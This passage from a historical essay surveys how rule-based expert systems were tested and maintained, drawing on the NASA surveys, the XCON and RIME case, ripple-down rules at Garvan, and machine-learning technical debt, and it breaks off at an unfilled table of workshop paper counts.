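In 1990, Miller proposed concentrating tests on the limits in the rules, because larger errors are likely to have been found earlier. For a condition such as "age below 60", a tester would try the limit itself, values just below and just above it, and values far below and far above it. That makes five tests for one condition, 25 for two and 125 for three. Miller therefore also offered weaker versions with only one value per condition, or with three, which reduces the 125 tests to 27.

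Abel, Knauf and Gonzalez generated a large set of cases and then reduced it. *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) calls the large set "quasi exhaustive" and the final one "reasonable". The method identifies critical values, at which an input can trigger a particular output, and works out which inputs each output depends on. The developers then use their own criteria to remove more cases.

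Suppose a bank's system has four inputs with five critical values each. Testing every combination takes 5^4 = 625 cases. If the interest rate depends on only two of the inputs and the credit limit on the other two, each output needs only 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. One case can test a combination for both outputs at once, so 25 cases are enough. If the bank keeps only the three most important values of each input, it needs 3 × 3 = 9 cases.

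The reduction depends on an accurate analysis of dependencies. If the credit limit should depend on past defaults but no rule links the two, the analysis treats them as unrelated and may discard the combinations that would have revealed the omission.

Knauf and colleagues need a small set of cases because their way of judging answers takes a lot of work. Several experts and the system solve every case. The organizers then remove the names and ask each expert to rate all the solutions, including the expert's own. With five experts, each case has up to six solutions and 30 ratings, so 25 cases need up to 750 ratings and 625 cases need up to 18,750. The system's score on a case is the average of its ratings, with more weight for experts who were certain and who seem competent on that case. Experts count for less if they say "I don't know" or give their own solution a low rating. If an expert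 with competence 0.9 rates the system's answer 1, and one with competence 0.3 rates it 0, and both are certain, the score is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The last step is to replace rules whose answers scored worse than an expert's solution. The paper reports no trial of the procedure.

Simpler statistics were available. The kappa statistic corrects the agreement between a system and an expert for chance:

k = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

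Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which they agree and p_c the proportion on which they would agree by chance. For the program that always predicts "no bankruptcy", the two proportions are equal, at about 95%, so k = 0.

O'Keefe, Balci and Smith (1987) proposed a paired t-test for systems that produce numbers. As Preece explains it, the tester subtracts the expert's answer from the system's in each of n cases and calculates the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation, S. The confidence interval is

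d ± t × S/√n

where t comes from a standard table. The tester accepts the system as valid if the interval contains zero.

Suppose a system's recommended doses differ from an expert's by 10, −5, 20, 0 and 15 milligrams. The mean difference is 8, the standard deviation is about 10.4, and the 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 20.9, which contains zero, so the system passes. With 20 cases and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 3.1 to 12.9 and the system would fail. A developer could therefore make a system more likely to pass by testing it on fewer cases. Positive and negative errors also cancel out, so a system that gave half the patients far too much and the other half far too little could pass.

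Even a well-designed comparison with experts covers only part of validation. Preece notes that the first evaluations of MYCIN and of XCON, a program that configured computers, missed flaws that mattered outside the laboratory. XCON's test cases had covered too little, and nobody had evaluated MYCIN in the field. He recommends controlled laboratory experiments, followed by trials with real users to see whether the system improves their work.

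### How strong the evidence was around 2000

Preece called the evidence "sparse". He argued that the results were almost impossible to combine because the studies used different types of system and checkers with different capabilities. Even the planted faults, though similar in kind, differed subtly enough to make comparison hard. He knew of no data on mathematical proof or on cross-checking design documents. He found some evidence that the methods complemented one another, and no method was so weak that developers should drop it.

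To remedy this, Preece proposed a much larger experiment. Researchers would assemble examples of every type of expert system, including their design documents, and agree on a standard version of each checking method. They would then compile realistic kinds of fault from actual projects, plant them in the examples and run every method on enough faulty copies to get statistically significant results. Preece expected difficulties, partly because new types of system kept appearing and partly because developers did not like to advertise their failures. He first proposed the experiment in 1998 and was still proposing it in 2001. He added that software engineers knew hardly any more about how well their own methods worked.

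The five studies cover about nine systems, since two of the studies apparently used the same NASA program. Some of the researchers had ties to the tools they tested. Preece and Shinghal had helped to develop COVER, and Vignollet had co-written a detailed description of SACCO and SYCOJET. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the people who planted faults in GIBUS took precautions, but independent researchers had not repeated the experiments.

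None of the results Preece reports measures how much harm the methods prevented. The percentage of planted faults found gives the same weight to a misspelled message as to a rule that lets a battery destroy a satellite. To show that the methods prevented harm, researchers would have had to follow systems in use, some checked with the tools and some not, and compare their failures.

In 2000, a company with a large rule base would still have had good reason to try a checker. The tools had found real faults in systems already in use, and at SAIC they nearly doubled what people found by reading. The case for adopting the field's methods as a whole was much weaker, because nobody knew how many faults would remain afterward or whether the same effort spent on testing would have found more. Preece and colleagues gave this lack of evidence as one reason few developers used the tools. A neural network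 researcher would have had even less reason to be interested, since almost every system in the five studies was rule-based.

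## Surveys: what expert-system developers did in practice

By 1990 researchers often claimed that few expert systems went through the checks that ordinary software received, but hardly anyone had asked the developers. NASA had reason to ask, because it expected to use expert systems heavily in its planned space station, Freedom, and the people who wrote the station's software requirements had not considered such systems. Kelley and Hamilton of IBM and Culbert of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston summarize the resulting survey in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. They published the full survey in 1991.

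### Seventy answers about sixty projects

Seventy people replied, 93% of them developers and the rest users. Most of their systems performed some kind of diagnosis, and 73% were in aerospace. The systems took between 1 and 200 person-months to develop, with an average of 23. Respondents classed 70% of the systems as operational and the rest as prototypes, but they used the words loosely. One called a system "just a prototype but we have many users".

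For 52% of the systems, nobody had documented any requirements, which rules out verification as Preece defines it. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, point out that developers without requirements can only compare the system's answers with those of experts or users. An anomaly checker could still have run without written requirements, but Kelley and colleagues mention no such tool among the checks that developers used. They list function-based testing (66%), a review of the knowledge base by the expert (59%) and structure-based testing (44%). Some projects relied on just one of these. The team recommended investigating whether analysis tools would apply, which suggests that few projects had tried them.

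The figure for structure-based testing surprised the team, because researchers considered it hard to do on a rule base. The team found the explanation in interviews, which showed that many developers had tried to write cases covering the important rules but had never measured what proportion of the rules fired. They also tested each rule on its own. Such tests would miss the contradiction in the bank's loan rules, because no single rule contains it. Some developers said that anything more formal would take too much effort and slow them down.

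On average, the developers spent 24% of the development effort on verification and validation, which would be about five and a half person-months for a project of average size. Most of that work was running cases and asking the expert.

Many respondents were disappointed by their system's accuracy. Before development, 79% had expected it to be at least as accurate as the expert. Afterward, 75% estimated that it was less accurate than they had expected, 62% that it was less accurate than the expert, and 39% that its accuracy was below 90%. Yet 96% of those with an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as typical conventional software, and 51% thought it more reliable. All these figures are based on respondents' estimates, and users gave lower estimates than developers. French, Culbert and Hamilton later admitted in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification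 and Validation* that they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

### Why so few wrote requirements

Several developers associated requirements with the "waterfall" model of software development, in which a team finishes and approves each stage before starting the next. They wanted to build a prototype, show it to the expert and revise it. Some thought conventional methods would be disastrous for expert systems. Others compromised by building the prototype first, writing down what everyone now agreed it should do, and testing the system against that.

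The expert was often also the developer. Kelley and colleagues considered this risky, since experts may be unable to describe how they solve problems and seldom have the skills to build complex software. Determining test coverage was the most common problem, cited by 63% of respondents, but French and colleagues learned from the interviews that many of them did not know the techniques software engineers already had for it. Having experts as developers helps to explain this.

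NASA staff had suspected for some years that working habits mattered more than the rules themselves. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, blamed development methods that did not support verification, and argued that expert systems could be verified if developers documented their requirements properly. Kelley and colleagues' analysis of the space station's software rules gave this some support. They reduced the rules to 50 distinct requirements and judged that 34 could apply to expert systems without special difficulty. Of the other 16, four were a problem because they assumed a waterfall process and five because they assumed detailed written requirements. The remaining seven had more to do with the technology or with the dependence on experts. For example, a rule base has no obvious modules, and independent staff may be unable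 to check the system if only the project's own expert can judge its answers.

### How far to trust the answers

Kelley and colleagues knew of one earlier account of testing from the developers' side, a 1990 article by Constantine and Ulvila in *Expert Systems with Applications*. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary's summary, a 1991 survey by Daniel O'Leary found that validation rarely exceeded its budget and generally received a much smaller share of the total than developers had planned. They add that the work of building a system often displaces validation. Staying within budget is therefore no sign of good management, since a task that keeps losing money to other tasks will seldom overspend. But another 1991 survey, by O'Leary and Watkins, found at least one company with a "knowledge base manager", who made sure that somebody verified and validated every addition to a system.

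The literature can make this evidence look more extensive than it is. Tsai and colleagues print a table of "current industrial practice" and cite both the NASA survey and O'Leary's, but nearly all the figures match NASA's, so the table mostly repeats the same 70 answers six years later. It differs noticeably in two places. It gives 65% instead of 62% for systems less accurate than the expert, and it lists certainty factors as a problem for 86%, although Kelley and colleagues found that this was the least cited problem. Only seven respondents had used certainty factors, and six out of seven is 86%, so the table probably mixes a percentage of those seven with percentages of the whole sample.

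Other results also rest on small samples. All the users in the NASA survey rated verification and validation as hard, but users made up only 7% of the 70 respondents, or about five people. Among developers, 33% called it easy, 34% moderately difficult, 27% hard and 5% impossible.

The people who answered may also differ from those who did not. Kelley and colleagues give no response rate. In accounting, O'Leary and Watkins, in *Prior Surveys on Expert Systems in Accounting, Auditing and Related Areas*, describe a 1988 survey of expert-system use that was sent to 148 New York firms and drew 28 replies after three mailings. They took the low response as a sign of limited interest. People who fill in a questionnaire about verification probably care about it more than most, and aerospace has stricter habits than most industries, so the NASA figures may overstate how much verification the average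 developer of the time did. They may also understate it, because the systems were mostly small applications that ran separately from NASA's main software and were not subject to the controls that applied to, say, the space shuttle's flight software. A survey of expert systems inside larger safety-critical programs might have found more discipline.

None of these biases is likely to explain the main result. Even in a field known for careful engineering, and among people willing to discuss the subject, half the systems had no written requirements, and developers usually checked their systems with test cases and an expert's opinion.

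### A four-day course and two projects

NASA and IBM concluded that developers needed training in existing methods, and that this training could not wait for new research. They created a four-day course covering more than fifty techniques, some for expert systems and some from conventional software engineering, with worksheets for the most useful ones. Leading researchers reviewed the material. French and Hamilton (1992) wrote the text for readers with little or no background in verification or in ordinary programming. *Expert system verification and validation study*, a report on the contract, records five workshops in one reporting period and describes case-study exercises in which students applied the techniques to a realistic problem.

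The students liked the course. Several weeks after each session, the teachers contacted a small sample of students and asked how they were using what they had learned. The most common answer was that they had not yet had the opportunity. French and colleagues guessed that people had been free to attend because they were between projects, so the team decided to take the methods to projects that were already under way.

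The Bus Loss Smart System helped flight controllers at mission control diagnose electrical faults on the space shuttle. In the group that built it, the flight controller was usually the expert, the developer and the user. The group considered inspections too expensive and, in the consultants' words, saw requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". The developers tested the system by running simulations from scripts that a flight controller had written, using real data from the shuttle, and by inserting special rules that made certain faults occur at set times. They considered testing finished once the system had passed all of these special cases, of which there were about ten.

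The consultants wanted written requirements, a design document and a statement of what must be true before and after each procedure runs. For the final tests, they proposed scripts that included at least one failure of every bus, the shared electrical lines that the program monitored. Testers would record each error's severity, with a missed bus failure as the worst, and how many hours the system had been running. A statistical model would then use these records to estimate the program's reliability. A manager could compare that estimate with a target instead of relying on a report that the program had passed ten cases.

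When the consultants left, the developers had drafts of the requirements and the design, but formal testing had not begun. The developers had shown great interest, but French and colleagues doubted that they had kept to the plan.

The other project concerned prototypes that engineers had built to demonstrate automation for the space station. The consultants were to judge first whether each prototype was useful to flight controllers, and then whether it was correct enough for real operations. Much of the station's design had changed by the time a prototype was ready for evaluation, and none reached the second stage.

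French and colleagues called the results "only … moderately successful at best". They had expected cost to be the main objection, so they had cut their approach down to a few techniques. Two other problems proved harder. Six to eight months of consulting was too short for a team to learn to work this way without help, and the projects had no enforced development process, so nobody could require the team to continue. French and colleagues concluded that merely offering the techniques to commercial developers would probably have minimal impact.

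NASA mostly tried to teach ordinary software engineering. The consultants introduced the flight controllers' group to ten techniques, including inspections, decision tables and state diagrams. None of the ten was a program that searches a rule base for anomalies, and the developers were not yet close to needing one.

### Were the methods ever in general use?

These findings suggest that the methods were never widely adopted. If so, they had already failed to pass from researchers to most developers while companies were still building expert systems, and machine learning cannot have caused that part of the failure. A typical developer of 1990 who moved to machine learning could have taught new colleagues to run test cases and consult an expert, but not to compute labels or search for gaps, having never done either.

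The NASA survey alone cannot establish this for the whole period, because several of the better checkers were only a few years old in 1990 or did not yet exist, and developers might have adopted them later. Lydiard, writing in 1992, found that most checking tools were used only in academia and that few were on sale. Commercial packages often included simpler aids such as cross-reference lists, but developers used these for debugging and hardly ever for verification. Five years later, Preece and colleagues were still trying to explain why so few developers used the tools, so widespread adoption in the meantime is unlikely.

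However, organizations outside the universities had a good deal of expertise that could be lost. Lockheed had developed CHECK and EVA. A team at SAIC was working on methods for the nuclear industry, and the industry's research institute had recently supported a training facility for expert systems. In Europe, the VIVA project planned to combine several research tools, including SACCO and SYCOJET, into one set and test it on applications mainly from the European Space Agency and the classification society Lloyd's Register. The teachers of NASA's course also did research, and *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems* includes French and Hamilton's work on a design language among its selected papers.

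Some ordinary developers had access to a rule checker. Many of the systems in the NASA survey ran on packages such as NASA's CLIPS, which supplied an inference engine and left the developer to write the rules. Lydiard reports that CLIPS came with a basic utility that compared each rule with standards the developer had defined. Developers had to write those standards first, which is close to writing requirements, and half of them had not written any requirements.

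The specialists themselves thought developers lacked what they needed. In February 1992 NASA and the electricity industry's research institute held a workshop in Houston to start turning research into "products" that developers could use, according to French and Hamilton's summary. Participants discussed the lack of testing tools, and one suggested making do with the tracing functions already built into commercial packages. They also planned a collection of rule bases with known errors, so that developers could compare tools. French and Hamilton wanted the course to cover the documents that make checking easier, such as test plans and problem reports, but worried that a long list of them would put students off verification altogether.

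## Case reports: maintaining XCON, other expert systems and machine-learning systems

Most of the systems in NASA's survey were small, and the survey recorded them at a single moment. XCON is much better documented. It was a large expert system that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran and kept changing for about a decade.

### XCON's growth

A typical VAX-11 computer from DEC had about 90 components, according to John McDermott's *The Formative Years*. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others left out necessary ones. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the job had failed. In December 1978 McDermott, at Carnegie Mellon University, began a rule-based program to do it, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. The program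 added or replaced parts until an order was complete, then drew diagrams showing where each part belonged.

Before DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980, six experts examined its results on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history that draws on the developers' papers, reports that the experts found errors, the developers changed the rules, and the program processed the same orders again. Preece's complaint about XCON's test cases was fair, since 50 orders could cover only a small part of the combinations customers might choose from hundreds of components.

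XCON's rule base grew quickly, reaching 6,200 rules after seven years according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Accounts give very different sizes, mostly because they refer to different dates.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | about 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980 (delivery to DEC) | about 750 | Polit |
| End of 1980 | about 850 | KubeDojo |
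| About a year after delivery | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 (conference talk) | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

XCON had 2,500 rules in 1983, a figure that later summaries sometimes give as its final size. In 1989, when members of DEC's team published *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective on a decade of work, XCON alone had 10,129 rules.

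Part of this growth came from the program's success, as DEC extended it from one VAX model to a second in 1981, to two more machines in 1982, and by November 1983 to every system it sold in significant volume. Existing rules also changed. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report that about half of them changed every year, which for 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993), describing a later configuration program, cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. The two figures are not independent, since Judith Bachant of DEC co-wrote the 1987 paper and published the estimate that Wright cites.

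At first DEC did not have the right people to make all these changes. Polit, who worked there, says that the company could not just keep the university's program running as delivered. DEC chose the maintenance group without regard to AI expertise, and nobody in it knew OPS4, the language McDermott had used to write the rules. The group needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. When XSEL arrived, a related program that helped sales staff put orders together, the XCON group had no time for it and DEC had to train others. The company then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

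Some former technical editors became mentors who reviewed XCON's output and reported problems. According to KubeDojo, wrong or missing rules became less common over time, but missing component descriptions remained a problem. XCON had about 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983. Even a correct rule gives a wrong configuration if the database lists the wrong width for a disk drive.

### How one new rule could change what the others did

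XCON's engine worked forward from the facts, whereas MYCIN's worked backward from a goal. In each cycle, XCON found all the rules whose conditions matched the current state of the order, chose one and carried out its action. The action changed the state, so different rules might match in the next cycle. In 1980, XCON had 666 rules for configuring orders and another 106 for producing the output. Each configuring rule could follow any of about three others and lead to any of about three more. An ordinary order took about 800 steps.

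In a simplified example, one rule puts the next disk drive into the first cabinet with enough room. DEC then introduces a heavy drive that has to stand at the bottom of a cabinet, so a maintainer adds a rule that puts any heavy drive into an empty cabinet. When the next drive is heavy, both rules match. The engine fires the rule with more conditions, which is the new one, as the maintainer intended.

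Now an order arrives with one heavy drive, four ordinary drives and two cabinets. The heavy drive takes the empty cabinet, which the ordinary drives would have needed. A third rule adds another cabinet because they no longer fit. A fourth rule supplies a short cable whenever two connected drives are in neighboring cabinets. Two connected drives are now too far apart for this rule to fire, so the cable is missing. The maintainer did not change the third or fourth rule, and the new rule does not mention adding cabinets or cables.

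An anomaly checker would have helped little here. It could have reported that two rules for placing drives overlapped, but the overlap was intentional. The fault came from the order of events, which the usual definitions of an anomaly do not cover. Those definitions also do not fit rules like XCON's, which constantly alter a half-finished configuration.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace trouble in large rule bases to two causes. Nobody had stated clearly what each rule was for, and the engine's way of choosing between matching rules was implicit, which made its behavior hard to predict. MYCIN had a similar problem, in that people found it difficult to modify rules they had not written.

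DEC responded with RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), a new rule language and programming method. In the old program, a rule might mix knowledge about disk drives with conditions that served only to make it fire at the right moment. RIME separated the two. Each rule belonged to a named part of the configuration task and had a stated role in a fixed procedure. Some rules proposed actions, others ruled some of these out, others chose among the remainder, and others carried out the choice. In the example, the old and the new rule would both propose a place for the heavy drive, and another rule would explicitly reject the unsuitable one. A maintainer could find all the rules that affected the decision in one part of the program. Wright adds that dividing the rules into modules allowed maintainers to specialize.

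RIME would not necessarily have prevented the cable problem, because the cable rule belongs to a different part of the task and still depends on where earlier rules have put the drives. Soloway and colleagues assessed whether RIME could make maintenance easier while DEC was still writing the new version of XCON, so their paper could not show whether changes took less time afterward. One of the three had also helped to develop RIME.

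### Did XCON fail?

The 1987 paper reports that XCON performed satisfactorily and that DEC rewrote it because it was becoming harder to change. Yen and colleagues, who were recommending their own programming system, called its maintenance a "nightmare", but they too accepted that it performed satisfactorily. By contrast, Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* states that "expensive rewriting" was needed to restore the operation of the system. People often cite XCON as a warning that rule-based systems fail when they grow too large.

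The same teaching page repeats the usual figures for XCON's success: 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy, and savings of $25 million a year. These are estimates from the company's era, and the page does not define accuracy. If it means the proportion of correct orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the 80,000 were wrong. DEC evidently considered this good enough, since it made the program an integral part of manufacturing and was still enlarging it nine years after delivery. Others took XCON as a model. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) analyzed it and three similar systems to develop better tools for building more of them.

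XCON apparently went out of use in the early 1990s, but the usual sources for that date are poor and do not establish the reason. The papers document a useful program that needed trained staff for as long as DEC's products kept changing. A smaller company might not have been able to afford those staff. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, and the systems' inability to use large amounts of data, among the technical reasons the expert-system industry failed.

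### What became of the other early systems

DEC's persistence was unusual. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that translated astronomers' requests into the details needed to schedule the telescope, and calls it one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

In 1995 Grandon Gill published *Early Expert Systems* in *MIS Quarterly*. Working from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, he telephoned the organizations behind many of the systems to learn what had happened to them by 1992. About a third of the systems were thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been dropped.

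Gill found that the main reasons for these losses were managerial, and that poor technical performance and disappointing savings did not explain most of them. Users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the organization had not managed the move from development to maintenance, or its priorities had shifted. DEC had faced at least two of these problems and had paid to solve them. Better anomaly checkers would have saved few of the systems in Gill's study, because a system whose only developer has resigned may contain no contradictions. Written requirements and a record of why each rule existed might have helped more, because a successor could have learned from them what the developer knew.

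The study has limits. A 1987 catalogue probably included mostly systems that somebody was proud of, and people asked years later why a project ended may blame a reorganization rather than their own work. Gill also did not compare the systems with conventional programs of the same age, and companies abandon many of those within five years too.

### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

A medical laboratory in Sydney drew a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of maintenance. GARVAN-ES1, developed at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, wrote comments on thyroid hormone test results to help the doctors who had ordered the tests. It went into routine use in the mid-1980s, which was rare for a medical expert system. Experts already agreed with the great majority of its comments then, but correcting the rest took so many additions that its rule base roughly doubled over the next few years.

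Paul Compton, who worked on the system, and Bob Jansen argued in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1990) that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on what they are arguing against. A specialist will mention different facts when distinguishing an underactive thyroid from a healthy one than when distinguishing it from the effect of a drug. When developers turn such a justification into a general rule, the rule also fires in situations where the justification does not hold. Developers then add conditions to stop it, and after several years the rule has become a long list of exceptions that is hard to read.

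Compton's alternative, ripple-down rules, keeps the situation. Suppose a system has a single rule: if the level of TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. (TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.) The system stores the rule together with the case that prompted it, that of a patient with high TSH who was taking no medication. Later it gives the same report for a patient who already takes thyroid hormone tablets, and the pathologist would rather say that the dose may be too low. The correction takes four steps:

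1. The pathologist marks the report as wrong and enters the right comment.
2. The program compares the new patient with the stored case and lists the differences.
3. The pathologist chooses the difference that matters, "takes thyroid hormone".
4. The program adds an exception beneath the original rule and stores the new patient's case with it.

The system consults the exception only after the original rule has fired, so the exception cannot affect reports that come from other rules, whereas a new rule in XCON could. It also cannot change the report for the first patient, who does not take the hormone. Each stored case serves as a regression test that the program runs before accepting the correction. The pathologist needs no programmer and does not have to understand the rest of the rule base. In the early 1990s, pathologists at another Sydney hospital, St Vincent's, used the method to build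 PEIRS, which had about 2,000 rules and commented on many kinds of laboratory test.

The protection covers only the stored cases. If the system had correctly reported an underactive thyroid for another patient on tablets, and nobody had stored that case, the exception would now change the report without warning. Ripple-down rules can also make a rule base repetitive, because the program cannot infer that an exception holds for several rules, and an expert may have to enter it under each one. Much of such a rule base would be redundant by the anomaly checkers' standards, but this redundancy is the tradeoff for keeping the effects of each change in one place.

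The method kept a small following. The proceedings of *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, include a section on it with five papers, whose subjects include a busy call center and the sorting of web documents. They also have a section on knowledge acquisition and machine learning, so the two subjects still shared a workshop in 2004, though it accepted only 19 papers in all.

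Machine learning also had a direct link to the Sydney laboratory through Ross Quinlan, who helped develop GARVAN-ES1 but is much better known for his algorithms that learn decision trees from examples. Thyroid records from the Garvan Institute became a standard data set for testing such algorithms, and thousands of students and researchers have probably used it. Tests on a fixed data set can show whether a program learns to reproduce the experts' comments, but not that those comments needed correcting year after year, as the laboratory's staff later found.

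### Technical debt in machine learning

Companies that put learned models into service soon had maintenance problems too. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described these problems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers had used the term "technical debt" since the early 1990s for the future maintenance work that shortcuts and hidden dependencies create in ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning adds several kinds of debt that are hard to detect because they exist at the level of the whole system rather than in the code.

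They called one of these entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a bank replaces its loan rules with a model that multiplies an applicant's income and savings, measured on the same scale, by two weights and adds the results. If income and savings rise and fall together in the training data, the algorithm may give each a weight of 0.3. The bank then stops collecting data on savings and retrains the model. The weight on income rises to 0.6, although nobody meant to change how the model treats income. An applicant with a high income and no savings now gets a much better score.

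This resembles the effect of a new rule in XCON, but the change can spread further and is harder to trace. Adding a rule doesn't change the text of the other rules, and a maintainer can list the rules that fired before and after, whereas retraining can alter every number in a model. The proposed remedies are more alike. RIME divided XCON's rules into parts so that maintainers could work on one at a time, and Sculley and colleagues suggest splitting a large model into separate ones where the problem allows it. In both cases the parts still affect one another through their outputs.

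Ripple-down rules closely resemble what the Google paper calls a correction cascade. A team has a model that almost solves its problem, so it trains a second model to adjust the first one's output, and later perhaps a third to adjust the second's. Sculley and colleagues warn against this because improving the first model can make the whole chain worse once the later models have been trained to correct its mistakes. Compton also stacked corrections, but he avoided this danger by never editing a rule after adding it, which isn't possible for a company that retrains its models every week.

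XCON had data dependencies too. It relied on thousands of component descriptions, and engineers elsewhere in DEC changed the products that those descriptions covered. Google's teams similarly relied on inputs that other teams produced and could alter without notice. Models can also keep inputs that contribute almost nothing but will cause errors if they change. A program can list every unused input in a rule base in seconds. With a learned model, the team has to retrain without each input in turn and measure the difference.

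An undeclared consumer is a program or team that uses a model's output without telling the model's maintainers. The maintainers may then improve the model and break something they have never heard of. Expert systems could have undeclared consumers too, and the developer in NASA's survey whose prototype had many users was in much the same position. XCON and XSEL had a safer arrangement, because XSEL could pass a customer's special wishes to XCON only through a limited set of commands that both teams knew.

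Hidden feedback loops have no real counterpart in hand-written rules. A model that chooses which products to show a customer influences what the customer buys, and those purchases become its next training data. Two models can influence each other this way without any connection between their programs. A graph algorithm can find the loop in a circular rule base because the whole loop is in the rules, whereas a feedback loop runs through the customers' behavior. XCON's output could lead to a change in its rules only if a person read the output and decided to change them.

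The reference list in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* includes works on software design and large learning systems, but nothing on maintaining expert systems. This looks like reinvention without credit, but the evidence is weak because DEC's and Google's engineers had both learned from ordinary software engineering that programs should consist of parts with few connections. The omission was still a loss, because DEC had published figures for the growth of its system and the share of rules that changed each year, whereas the Google paper describes types of problem without measuring how often they occur or what they cost.

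Rules also returned as a way to repair learned models. Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), some of whom kept a layer of hand-written rules on top of a model to catch errors that retraining had not removed. Such a layer is a small rule base that changes every time someone notices a new error. An anomaly checker could examine the rules but could not establish whether a rule was still needed after the next retraining, because that depends on what the new model gets wrong.

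### Hospital alerts that stopped without notice

If the lessons of expert systems had only failed to pass from rules to machine learning, programs that still consisted of rules should have benefited from them. Hospitals' electronic record systems offer a way to check this, because they contain many alerts that are mostly if-then rules similar to MYCIN's.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, published by Adam Wright and colleagues in 2016, reports four cases of alerts that went wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The rule identified the drug by an internal code. When that code changed in another system, nobody updated the rule, so it missed patients whose records had the new code. In Google's terms, the alert was an undeclared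 consumer of the drug codes.

The other three cases had different causes. An alert about testing children for lead stopped working after someone edited its rule by mistake. An upgrade of the record software set off many false alerts. A fault in an outside company's classification of drugs caused an alert to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

The methods of the 1980s and 1990s would have caught some of these errors. Rerunning a few trusted cases after every change, as ripple-down rules do automatically, would have immediately exposed the damaged lead rule, and probably the faulty upgrade too. A checker that compares each condition with a list of permitted values could have found the obsolete amiodarone code, but only if the hospital had removed the old code from the list. Examining the rules alone would not have revealed the error in the drug classification,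 because the rule was correct. To notice that error, someone has to monitor how often each alert appears and investigate sudden changes.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds had one at least once a year. Doctors who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportions could be lower. The team then collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States and published an analysis of them in 2018. The maintainers of MYCIN and XCON had dealt with all three of the most frequent causes, which were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in deciding what it should do, and new terms or concepts that the rule did not cover.

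In most of these cases, the hospital learned of the fault because a user reported it. Doctors soon complain about an alert that keeps appearing for the wrong patients. They are much less likely to notice one that has stopped appearing, so the collection probably contains too few cases of this kind.

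## Publication counts: the rise and end of the research meetings

The two main series of meetings on checking rule bases apparently ended about 17 years before 2016, when doctors in Boston described their hospital's faulty alerts. The records of those meetings show how large the field became and roughly when it shrank.

### From 25 papers a year to eight

The older series was a workshop at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Daniel O'Leary counts about 125 papers from the first five workshops, between 1988 and 1992, in *Verification and Validation of Intelligent Systems*, his introduction to a selection of them. He attributes the growing interest partly to the large number of expert systems built since the mid-1980s, and partly to their use in critical work such as aerospace and medicine. NASA, DARPA (the US defense research agency) and ESPRIT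 (a European research program) paid for large projects. IJCAI, the main international AI conference, had a workshop on the subject at every meeting from 1989 to 1993. The European AI conference had several, and there were winter workshops in Houston and Orlando.

Researchers could compare their tools at these meetings. Zlatareva's DIVER, for example, took 10 minutes to find the anomalies in one system, whereas COVER had taken three and a half hours. But outsiders saw little of this work. The proceedings went mainly to people who had attended, and O'Leary's selection reprinted only 11 of the 125 papers. Some of the others probably reached journals in another form, but a newcomer in 1995 would have had trouble finding the rest.

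O'Leary hoped that a second collection would appear five years later, covering 1993 to 1998. It is unclear whether one did. By the end of that period there were fewer papers to choose from. The contents page for AAAI's 1993 *Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* lists at least 22 papers, close to the earlier average of 25 a year. The page for AAAI's 1997 *Verification & Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* lists 10, and AAAI's page for 1998 lists eight, including "Where Do We Go From Here?" and Preece's "Building the Right System Right". Preece proposed a large experiment that year which would have needed many groups, but a workshop with eight papers had few to recruit. It is also unclear whether the series continued after 1998.

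The European symposium, EUROVAV, began in Cambridge in 1991. Lemoine (1991) announced the first meeting to online discussion groups in *Workshop on V&V of KBS*, which listed the software company Logica as its sponsor, in association with the European Commission and the British trade department. The symposium then met every two years. The 1995 meeting had a companion workshop on formal specification, advertised in the same call for participation, *EUROVAV-95*.

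| Year | AAAI workshop | EUROVAV |
|---|---|---|
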